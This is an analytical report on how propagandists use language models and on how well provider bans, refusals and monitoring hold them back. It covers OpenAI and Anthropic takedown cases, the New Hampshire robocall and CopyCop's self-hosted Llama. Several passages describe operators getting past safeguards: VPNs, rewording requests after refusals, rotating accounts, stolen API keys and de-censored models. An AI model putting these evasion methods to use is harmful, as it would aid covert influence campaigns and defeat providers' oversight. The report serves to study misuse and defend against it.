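The large fixed costs of running an open model can keep a hosted model competitive in bigger campaigns too. If the operator of the ten-million-post campaign bought $200,000 of chips to run a very large open model, the ceiling would rise from $70,000 to $270,000. But short posts probably do not require a model of that size.

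### How far to trust the inputs

Musser's wage data came from a few reports on Russian operations. BuzzFeed News found job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, and reported on the agency's budget. In 2022, Cyber Front Z, an apparently related operation, offered a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka a job paying between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour.

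The two operations also set different quotas. Cyber Front Z expected its employees to write 200 comments a shift, or about 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency expected only five or six tweets an hour. Musser sampled wages and output separately, so some samples combine one employer's pay with the other's quota. Pairing each employer's pay with its own quota gives roughly 6 to 14 cents per comment at Cyber Front Z and, if the agency's wages are estimated from its budget, 58 cents to $1.09 per tweet there. The midpoint of 36 cents falls outside both ranges.

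The main conclusion holds despite this problem. With the other inputs unchanged, the ceiling with an open alternative is about $26,000 at Cyber Front Z's rates and $140,000 at the agency's. Both are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that leaked documents suggest Russia spends on digital influence operations, according to *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026).

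The review speed is also a rough guess. Musser took it from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code, since nobody had published figures for propagandists. Raising α from 2 to 10 lowers the ceiling from about $185,000 to $46,000. But the gap between the two models' shares of usable outputs can matter more than either of these inputs. If half of the open model's outputs were usable, against 75% of the hosted model's, the ceiling would be about $490,000. With shares of 97% and 99%, it would be about $15,000.

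The gap is most likely to be this small for short posts. Musser warns that a model may be reliable enough for tweets but not for fake news articles, so p measures performance on one task rather than general ability. A restriction could do almost nothing against a comment campaign and still hinder someone who needs long, well-informed articles in a difficult language.

The model also treats social media accounts as free, because it assumes an existing propaganda outlet that is only deciding how to write its posts. Musser acknowledges that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that phone verification for a fake account cost an average of about ten cents on X or Instagram. Upkeep can cost far more. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimated the cost of manipulating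 Community Notes, the system on X in which users vote on fact-checking notes. It put upkeep at $3 a month per account, for a phone plan, and each vote at only five cents.

If each account posts ten times a day for a year, ten million posts would require about 2,740 accounts, which would cost almost $100,000 at $3 a month each. That is about a tenth of the cost of the posts if people review them, but more than half if nobody does. An operator who has automated the writing may therefore lose more from a platform removing accounts than from an AI company's ban.

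### What has changed by 2026

Musser priced a 40-token post from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at about a quarter of a cent. The prices below cover the same 40 tokens of output. Prompts cost extra, as does any reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a million posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $60 | $2,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $1,600 |
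| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | $3.96 | $158 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak hours | $1.32 | $53 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows that the company's most capable model still costs two-thirds as much per token as GPT-4 did, but OpenAI also sells the far cheaper Luna. The DeepSeek prices, from the company's *Models & Pricing*, are for open-weight models that it hosts itself. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours.

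Cheaper computing makes little difference when people review every output. If the computing were free, the ceiling in the main example would fall only from $70,000 to $58,000. In an unreviewed campaign, however, Musser's assumption that all models cost the same to run does not hold. Ten million usable posts would cost about $21,000 from Astra and $2,300 from V4 Pro, even if V4 Pro produced more unusable ones. The propagandist would therefore choose V4 Pro, the open-weight model, even if Astra were not monitored. A closed model can also be the cheapest option, since Luna would cost less than $300. A government could easily afford any of these sums.

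Running these models where DeepSeek can't monitor their use means renting or buying chips, and renting has become more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in rental prices for the H100, one of these chips. Even so, if one such chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, it could generate all 14.3 million outputs in about 159 hours. At $1.60 an hour, that would cost roughly $250, probably less than the engineer's time.

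Providers have made some bans more expensive to get around. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new customer needs a phone number to create a first API key, but generally not to use ChatGPT. If the cheap verifications in the Cambridge index are a guide, this adds little to the penalty. Identity checks could add more. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may require proof of a person's identity or a business's registration for some models. If such a check raised the cost of each ban to $100, the propagandist in the main example would leave at a detection rate of about one output in 19,000, but the ceiling would still be $70,000.

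OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service to new users. New users who want to train a model on a particular style of propaganda now have more reason to choose open weights.

Refusals further complicate the comparison. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts promoting harmful claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They excluded claims that their fact-checks had rated true, and counted a response as compliant if it kept the claim's harmful content or made it worse. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro complied 61.7% of the time, against 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Small models from the French company Mistral complied more than 87% of the time.

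A model's compliance rate differs from p, because an operator might rephrase a refused request or find a compliant answer too badly written to use. But if refusals push p1 below p2, the right side of Musser's inequality becomes negative, and the propagandist prefers the open model even if the provider never detects anyone. Refusals may also cost less than the formula implies, because software can discard most of them before an employee reads them. They still waste computing power and expose the account to detection, but they take up little paid time.

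### Convenience

All these calculations assume that propagandists choose the cheapest method. Musser doubted this, noting that Russian operations made little use of fabricated video for years after the technology existed. As with the fake profile pictures, ease of use seemed to matter more than quality. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because operators had copied its answers without reading them. These operators had chosen a monitored service even though, on Musser's figures, a fine-tuned open model would have been cheaper for all but fairly small campaigns.

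If such an operator gives up after a ban, the restriction achieves far more than the $70,000 figure suggests. If the operator goes back to human writers, the cost is up to $2.67 million in the main example. Other operators have switched models. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) found support for earlier evidence that the Russian network CopyCop used models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The $70,000 ceiling therefore applies to operators who are willing and able to change models, and evidence about real operators is needed to establish how many there are.

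## Bans and traces on hosted services: OpenAI, Anthropic and the New Hampshire robocall

Most public evidence on how propagandists use hosted models comes from the companies that run them. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes similar reports. Both companies' logs contain drafts and office memos that outside investigators rarely see.

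Both also grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. Category One covers material that stays within one community on one platform, Category Four covers material that reaches the established press, and Category Six covers operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence. The scale measures how far material spreads, so an operation can score highly without changing anyone's mind.

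### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two groups whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One was the Russian group that claimed credit for the Bandera hoax in Peru. OpenAI called it Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the invented head of an organisation named the Social Research Center.

The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. It had real employees there who, Antoniuk reported, seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employers were Russian. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

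The operators, like the Burke Institute's promoters, used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia. They used ChatGPT mostly to work on memos to an unknown superior. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), the memos covered pay scales and decisions to hire and fire, and OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the centre.

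Some of the group's fakes did damage. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. In another fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of the group's recordings, but voicing a script takes an actor or another tool.

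OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. NPR reported that the rating reflected the public response from the Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI could see the Peruvian and Polish press coverage itself, but the story of the fake email behind that coverage comes from the operators' memos. In other memos the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

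The bans came too late to prevent the successes that the operators had already described to their superiors using ChatGPT. The operators lost a tool for writing memos, translating and drafting some fakes, but the centre's employees could continue their research without it as long as they were still paid. Public exposure probably hurt the centre more, because its staff and contacts can now learn who was paying.

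### Bogus Bylines and the Burke Institute

The Iranian group, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, also connected through VPNs but used ChatGPT much more directly in its propaganda. Its members prepared the articles and pitches for their seven invented authors, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm.

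The articles received a Category Four rating and the comments only a Category Two. Roughly a dozen outlets carried the articles, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But Johnson reported that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, so their higher rating reflects where they appeared more than how many people read them.

The articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of its report, so the campaign had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans. Closing the accounts did not remove articles already published. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, which has since taken down the author pages. Posts by another persona were still on the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, when NPR published its story.

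The gap between the articles and the comments fits Nimmo's point that it is hard to get material in front of people. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains a cleaner comparison. An operator tied to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. An account with more than 600,000 followers drew over 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers drew 57. Since one prompt produced all the posts, the difference almost certainly came from the accounts. A ban therefore does less damage to an operator who already owns a popular account than to one who, like the Iranians, has to get past editors.

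In the Burke Institute case of August 2026, the operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but none of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models. The posts drew few views, and OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three.

The investigation still led from AI-written social media posts to the website, its copied scholarship and the Telegram channels, some of which had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. One operator had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize the channels' posts in Russian. Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the institute's list of experts included at least three of the council's own current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The operators could easily find another tool to write posts, but they would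 have to build a new institution to promote.

### The refused request about Japan's prime minister

Providers can't easily tell whether a refusal stops a campaign or sends the operator elsewhere, because they normally can't see what users do after they leave. OpenAI's February report includes a rare case of a user who came back and described what had happened.

In mid-October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user had already worked out six elements:

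- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing public anger at American tariffs
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on a campaign against Takaichi and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five elements but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

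OpenAI then searched for the campaign and found the hashtag on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, in posts starting in late October. Accounts created around that time had posted it with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The campaign therefore almost certainly went ahead without ChatGPT. The user's account and the public posts agree on the dates, the themes and an unusual phrase, so they are unlikely to concern different campaigns.

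It is much less clear what the operators used instead. In other reports, the user described locally run models. The user also claimed that teams in the same province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm these accounts. One Pixiv account marked four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used an image generator, but no evidence links a particular model to the Takaichi campaign.

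The operators may not have needed a replacement. The refused request was for advice on a plan that the user had mostly written, and one report said 300 people were doing this work in the province, enough to finish a plan without help. Refusing strategic advice did not stop this well-staffed state operation, but the case is weak evidence of how refusals would affect a small group that needs a model to write every post.

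The refusal may still have made the campaign less effective. The first hashtag was slightly unnatural Japanese, and in November accounts began to post the same memes with a more idiomatic version. ChatGPT might have caught the mistake at the planning stage. This is speculative, and at most the refusal left the operators with a clumsy slogan for a few weeks.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By late November, none of the videos OpenAI had found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's own count, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. OpenAI therefore found only the posts that had survived, and the removed ones may have done better. Still, this evidence suggests that the platforms hindered the campaign more than the refusal did.

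OpenAI learned all this because the account was still open at the end of October. If the company had closed it immediately after the refusal, it would not have received the status report and might have counted the refusal as a success. Watching a user can therefore reveal more than banning them, but the provider has to decide how long to keep serving someone it knows is planning a covert campaign.

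The account also gave OpenAI an unusual view of a state propaganda bureaucracy. The user described thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents from an American county court and posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. According to one update, the operation had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or about 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to public posts but could not check the rest.

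### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence cases.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Breakout category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-Russian radio and online content in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to the organisation Politology | 4 |
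| Articles and scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Four people producing content for Russian state media | None given |
| Propaganda plans and content in several languages | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | 3 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person supporting the Awami League party | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |
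| About 70 fake local news sites | A French advertising agency | 2 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | 2 |
| Impersonation of an activist to reach Iranians | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | 2 |
| Batches of 50 posts about Kenyan politics | One person in Kenya | 1 |

Most of the content drew little or no genuine interest. The operations that reached the most people used state media, which already had audiences. In the Central African Republic, the operator supplied material to a radio station that broadcast it daily on FM.

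The categories are fairly coarse. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI put Rybar, which had 1.4 million subscribers, in the same category.

Claude refused some requests, but the operators usually found a way to continue. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The same person used Claude to score the station's journalists partly on their political loyalty, and renamed the criteria in neutral terms after Claude objected. The company behind the Malaysian platform also softened its wording after refusals and kept building.

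These refusals still had some value, because an article that accuses a named person of being a militant could get that person arrested or killed, and a vaguer article is less likely to. A refusal can make an operation less harmful without ending it, and a count of banned accounts would not measure that reduction in harm.

The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using custom software to request 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. If the operator spread them evenly, each account handled only three or four, so losing an account would barely interrupt the work. A second program scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead, so some could still appear after Anthropic had closed every account, unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic expected the operator to return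 and built detection around the pattern of requests, which would stay the same if the operator signed up with a new phone number.

Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the French agency's network early, before the network could build a real audience. But the agency had registered its websites in mid-2025, and Anthropic cannot have banned it before December. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages by December or some later date. It seems at least as likely that the audience stayed small because few people wanted to read them.

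### Operators with more than one provider

A ban by one company does little if the operator already has an account with another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. The case in the Central African Republic started with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa. Lautman writes that the project had found invoices showing that Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

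Politology may also be connected to Dark Clark. The Latin American group asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. It also claimed credit for a false story, already linked to Politology, that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not establish that the same organisation was responsible, and the group's claim is weak evidence because it exaggerated so much.

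OpenAI has found other operators who turned up on another service or came back after a ban. Its October 2025 report linked the people behind A2Z, an operation it had disrupted in 2024, to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The ban may have pushed them to a competitor, or they may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists renewed activity by Storm-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts the company had banned in August 2024.

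None of these cases required open weights, and the second provider could at least also monitor the operator. The Kenyan operator lost access to Claude because OpenAI shared its findings.

### Stolen keys

The influence operators in Anthropic's report gained access through VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and intermediary services that hid their network addresses. The report's examples of stolen API keys come from hacking cases. In one of these, in spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using only stolen keys that belonged to Anthropic's customers.

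The attacker had collected keys that customers accidentally exposed in published software, and spread requests across them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The attacker took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns. A propagandist could use such records to choose whom to target.

Criminals also trade stolen keys. Brokers sell them to resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group secretly sent customers' requests to a different company's model while stealing their Anthropic credentials. In each case the keys came from Anthropic customers' systems, and Anthropic reported no break-in to its own systems.

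A provider can cancel a stolen key only after recognising that someone other than the customer is using it, and cancelling it interrupts the customer's own service. The customer also pays for the thief's use. Most propagandists probably have little reason to steal keys, since an ordinary account is cheap and easy to replace. Stricter identity checks could make stolen access more attractive, so providers that introduce them will also need to help customers protect their keys.

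### The New Hampshire robocall

OpenAI and Anthropic can close accounts and share evidence, but they cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Many of the people they ban also work for governments that approve of the work. The case of the fake robocall to New Hampshire voters ended differently, largely because the people responsible were in the United States.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for the November election. The number on their screens belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

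Investigators could trace the calls because each telephone company records where it received a call from. The state attorney general's office and an industry group that traces illegal robocalls worked backwards from the recipients to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, and then to its customer, the Texas business Life Corporation.

Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, compared the robocall recording with the output of many speech generators and concluded that software from ElevenLabs had probably produced it. Within a week of the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs, which ran its voice-cloning tool as a hosted service, had suspended the account involved.

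In February 2024 Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, revealed who had ordered the recording. He told NBC News that he had made it with ElevenLabs' tool for Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid him $150. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents in the primary, but Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the calls. Kramer admitted responsibility and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

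The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been just as illegal if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for vouching for the false number when it passed the calls on. In February 2024 the FCC had ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under existing robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them.

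New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

The ElevenLabs suspension came too late to affect the calls, because Carpenter needed the service only once and Kramer already had the recording. Hosting still helped, because it meant there was an account to find and close. If Carpenter had used a downloaded model such as VibeVoice, there would have been no account, but investigators could have followed the same telephone records. Both fines were for the way the calls were sent, so the case supports making distribution traceable more than it supports restricting voice models. The case was also unusually favourable to investigators, since social media accounts cannot be traced through a chain of regulated companies that are required to help.

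### Limits of the providers' evidence

Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says explicitly that they are not typical misuse, so averages across them are a poor guide to misuse in general. Two of the nine cases began with tips from outsiders, but this cannot be used to estimate the share of all operations that providers detect themselves, because the number that nobody has detected is unknown.

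The people who get caught may also be unusually careless. The Iranian users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. More disciplined operators would be harder to identify, and those who run their own models, as the Russian network CopyCop later did, no longer appear in the providers' data. A fall in the number of detected operations could therefore mean either that bans deter people or that propagandists have moved to services nobody monitors.

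The low ratings call for similar caution. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reported that when OpenAI published its first findings on influence operations in 2024, Josh Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 study of automated influence operations, warned against reading too much into them. The Category Five rating two years later showed that his caution was justified.

Both companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and no outside body can inspect their logs to see which cases they left out. OpenAI was itself the target of one operation it exposed, the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. But OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) did not exaggerate the threat, and reported finding no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. OpenAI also published a case that does not flatter it, in which Russians used its product for an operation that reached a European politician.

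The companies know least about what happens after a ban. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an operation once it goes live, and that it relies on public posts, other companies and outside researchers to learn what happened to the content. Displacement is therefore almost impossible to measure from the providers' reports alone, and the Takaichi case is an exception only because the user needed help with paperwork.

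Even a temporary ban can be useful if it is well timed. The former editor of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic's bans date from December or later, so they could not have affected that vote. In Kenya, the company acted at least eleven months before the general election due in August 2027, which gives the operator ample time to find another model. A ban in the last week of a campaign might do much more, because the operator would have to replace the tool while still needing material. No published case shows a provider banning an operator that close to a vote.

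Intelligence about an operation stays useful for longer. Once investigators know its websites, accounts and methods, platforms can remove the websites and accounts, and editors can check their contributors, whichever model the operator uses next. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told NPR that the Russian operatives' use of AI to save work had helped to get them caught. But operators can also read these reports. A group that pays researchers on another continent can afford to run an open-weight model for its memos, and if this one had done so, OpenAI would have seen much less of Dark Clark.

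## Propaganda made with downloaded models: CopyCop and Operation Overload

When propagandists run their own models, investigators have to work from published articles, exposed servers and the operators' own remarks. They have plenty of all three for CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that some researchers call Storm-1516. Its operators first used OpenAI's hosted models. Later they very probably made the switch that Musser had modelled, and ran modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers.

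The best-known operator is John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, attributed the websites to Dougan in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). It said he had support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2024, Dougan said that he owned the websites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

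### What DC Weekly gained from a hosted model

One of the earliest websites, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Its operators used it to plant invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rest of the site was news taken from other outlets, which made the site look genuine.

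Until September 2023 the operators copied this filler word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they started using a language model to rewrite articles. One article from that day still carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

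The change was abrupt, so Wack and colleagues could compare the site before and after it. They collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, just before the BBC exposed the site. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times the earlier rate, leaving out the two months before the change, when the operators had slowed down. Including those months would have made the increase look bigger.

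Copying and pasting already took very little effort, so the language model probably raised output by increasing the supply of suitable articles. The operators had depended on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted, and those sites published a limited number of articles. With a model, they could add the slant to a Fox News story or a Russian-language report. Leaked notes show that the model also scored articles for importance, probably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

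Wack and colleagues also tried to measure the range of topics. They fitted a statistical model that represents each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture, −Σ p log p, where p is a topic's share of the article. The entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. If the logarithms are natural, this is roughly the difference between splitting an article 92 to 8 between two topics and splitting it 84 to 16.

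The researchers interpreted the increase as more diverse coverage, but their average measures how mixed the topics are within each article. A site that published separate single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that coverage broadened. The researchers also scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned a subject, and the average for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The increase remained after they controlled for discussion of Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators had intended it.

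To find out whether the rewritten articles were less effective, the team showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, using ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both kinds substantially increased agreement with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. A test of 20 articles on one subject could miss a small difference, and this one did not measure whether the site could attract readers.

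The operators therefore published more material, and probably more varied material, without a clear loss of persuasiveness. But the study compares a hosted model with copying, and does not test an open-weight model. Wack and colleagues also acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time.

### From twelve websites to three hundred

In spring 2024 the network was still using hosted models. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified twelve websites connected to DC Weekly, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March. New articles appeared every 60 minutes, so software was probably posting them. Over 90 articles on one site included the operators' instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration".

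Recorded Future found many signs that the models were OpenAI's. If so, the company's safeguards did not stop the operators from getting the slant they wanted. Like the Burke Institute's promoters, the operators made requests that looked ordinary.

Exposure did not stop CopyCop's operators either. Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024. The operators registered 120 more websites between 10 and 12 May, according to the company's follow-up, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024).

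In 2025 the operators set up at least 300 websites. Of these, 94 targeted the German federal election and at least 141 posed as French media outlets. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had never used before. Recorded Future examined 35 sites aimed at American readers and found that only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

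### The evidence for self-hosting

The first clue, error text, is weak on its own. On 19 February 2025, one of the American sites published an article along with a model's reply, which stated that the model could not visit outside websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. This proves that a language model was involved but gives little indication of which one. Recorded Future thought the closest match was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and training data that ended in March 2023. The company acknowledges that models can be wrong about their own cutoff dates. It also calls this model Llama 3.1 in one passage, although March 2023 is the date Meta gave for the smallest original Llama 3.

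The server traces are stronger evidence. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of a chat program that people often use with self-hosted models. Such programs can also connect to models hosted elsewhere, so the page alone does not prove that he ran his own. In June 2025, Dougan showed a script to French television journalists, and the footage includes a command that restarts software for running models locally. This is good evidence that he was running a model himself, though it does not connect that model to particular articles.

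Dougan also described the arrangement publicly at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, where he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on. He later told the French journalists that he did not rely on commercial AI services. The footage supports these statements. Without it they would carry little weight, since *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he has also claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the hacker persona that released stolen Democratic Party documents in 2016.

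The Washington Post and the US Treasury both reported in 2024 that the GRU had helped pay for Dougan's AI servers. The Treasury said the think tank had built its own server to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block its activity. Outsiders can't fully check either account, but the two accounts are consistent with each other and with the technical evidence.

More evidence about the money emerged in November 2026, after hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026), an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, reports that a contact regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports had identified the contact as a member of a GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political influence operations. The payments support the link between Dougan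 and the GRU, but they predate Meta's release of Llama 3 in April 2024, so they are not evidence about his choice of model.

CopyCop's operators almost certainly ran language models on servers they controlled. They probably used the Llama 3 family, since Dougan mentioned Llama himself and Icard and colleagues later found further support for it. The exact version is close to a guess, since Recorded Future singled out two modified 8-billion-parameter models largely because they were the most popular of their kind. It is unknown how many of the articles came from self-hosted models, and the operators may have kept using models hosted by others for some tasks.

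### What the operators gave up

If Recorded Future is right about the model's size, the operators could run it on a personal computer, but it would be much less capable than the largest open-weight models.

The smaller model had trouble with formatting. The operators requested each article in JSON, a format that labels the parts of a text so that publishing software can separate headlines from paragraphs. Sometimes the model's output was a question about what structure they wanted, and the software published it. In June 2025, a supposed exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

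Recorded Future considers self-hosting a handicap for CopyCop, because the changes that stop a model from refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but the network's articles contained similar mistakes when it used OpenAI's models, and nobody has published error rates from before and after the switch. The more basic problem in both periods was that nobody read the articles before they went online.

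If the usable share of outputs fell, Musser's model suggests that this added little to the operators' costs, since nobody was checking the outputs. The errors did help investigators recognise the websites as part of the network, but an operator who replaces websites by the hundred can probably tolerate that.

Dougan complained about bias in the models, saying at the Moscow round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and calling for models trained from a Russian perspective. Removing a model's refusals does not change what it learned from its training data, so a modified Llama could still describe the war in terms he disliked. Fine-tuning on TASS articles might have helped, but there is no public evidence that TASS provided them or that Dougan completed the training.

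The leaked instructions show that OpenAI's models added a pro-Russian slant when asked. Dougan may have wanted a model that did so without being asked. If so, neither a hosted model nor a standard download met that need, and the main advantage of self-hosting was that no AI company could read his prompts or close his account.

### CopyCop in 2026

The network remained active in 2026. Hock reports that it tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes an attempt to make the Baltic countries seem unable to defend themselves.

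In Armenia the network spent months attacking Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan before the parliamentary election of 7 June, which he won. It then targeted an AI data centre in the town of Hrazdan that the American and Armenian governments were backing. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fake videos. The first imitated the technology site TechCrunch and warned of an imminent earthquake. The second used the name of a real Gizmodo journalist to question the centre's power supply. The third, posing as a message from Iran's military, seemed to threaten an attack.

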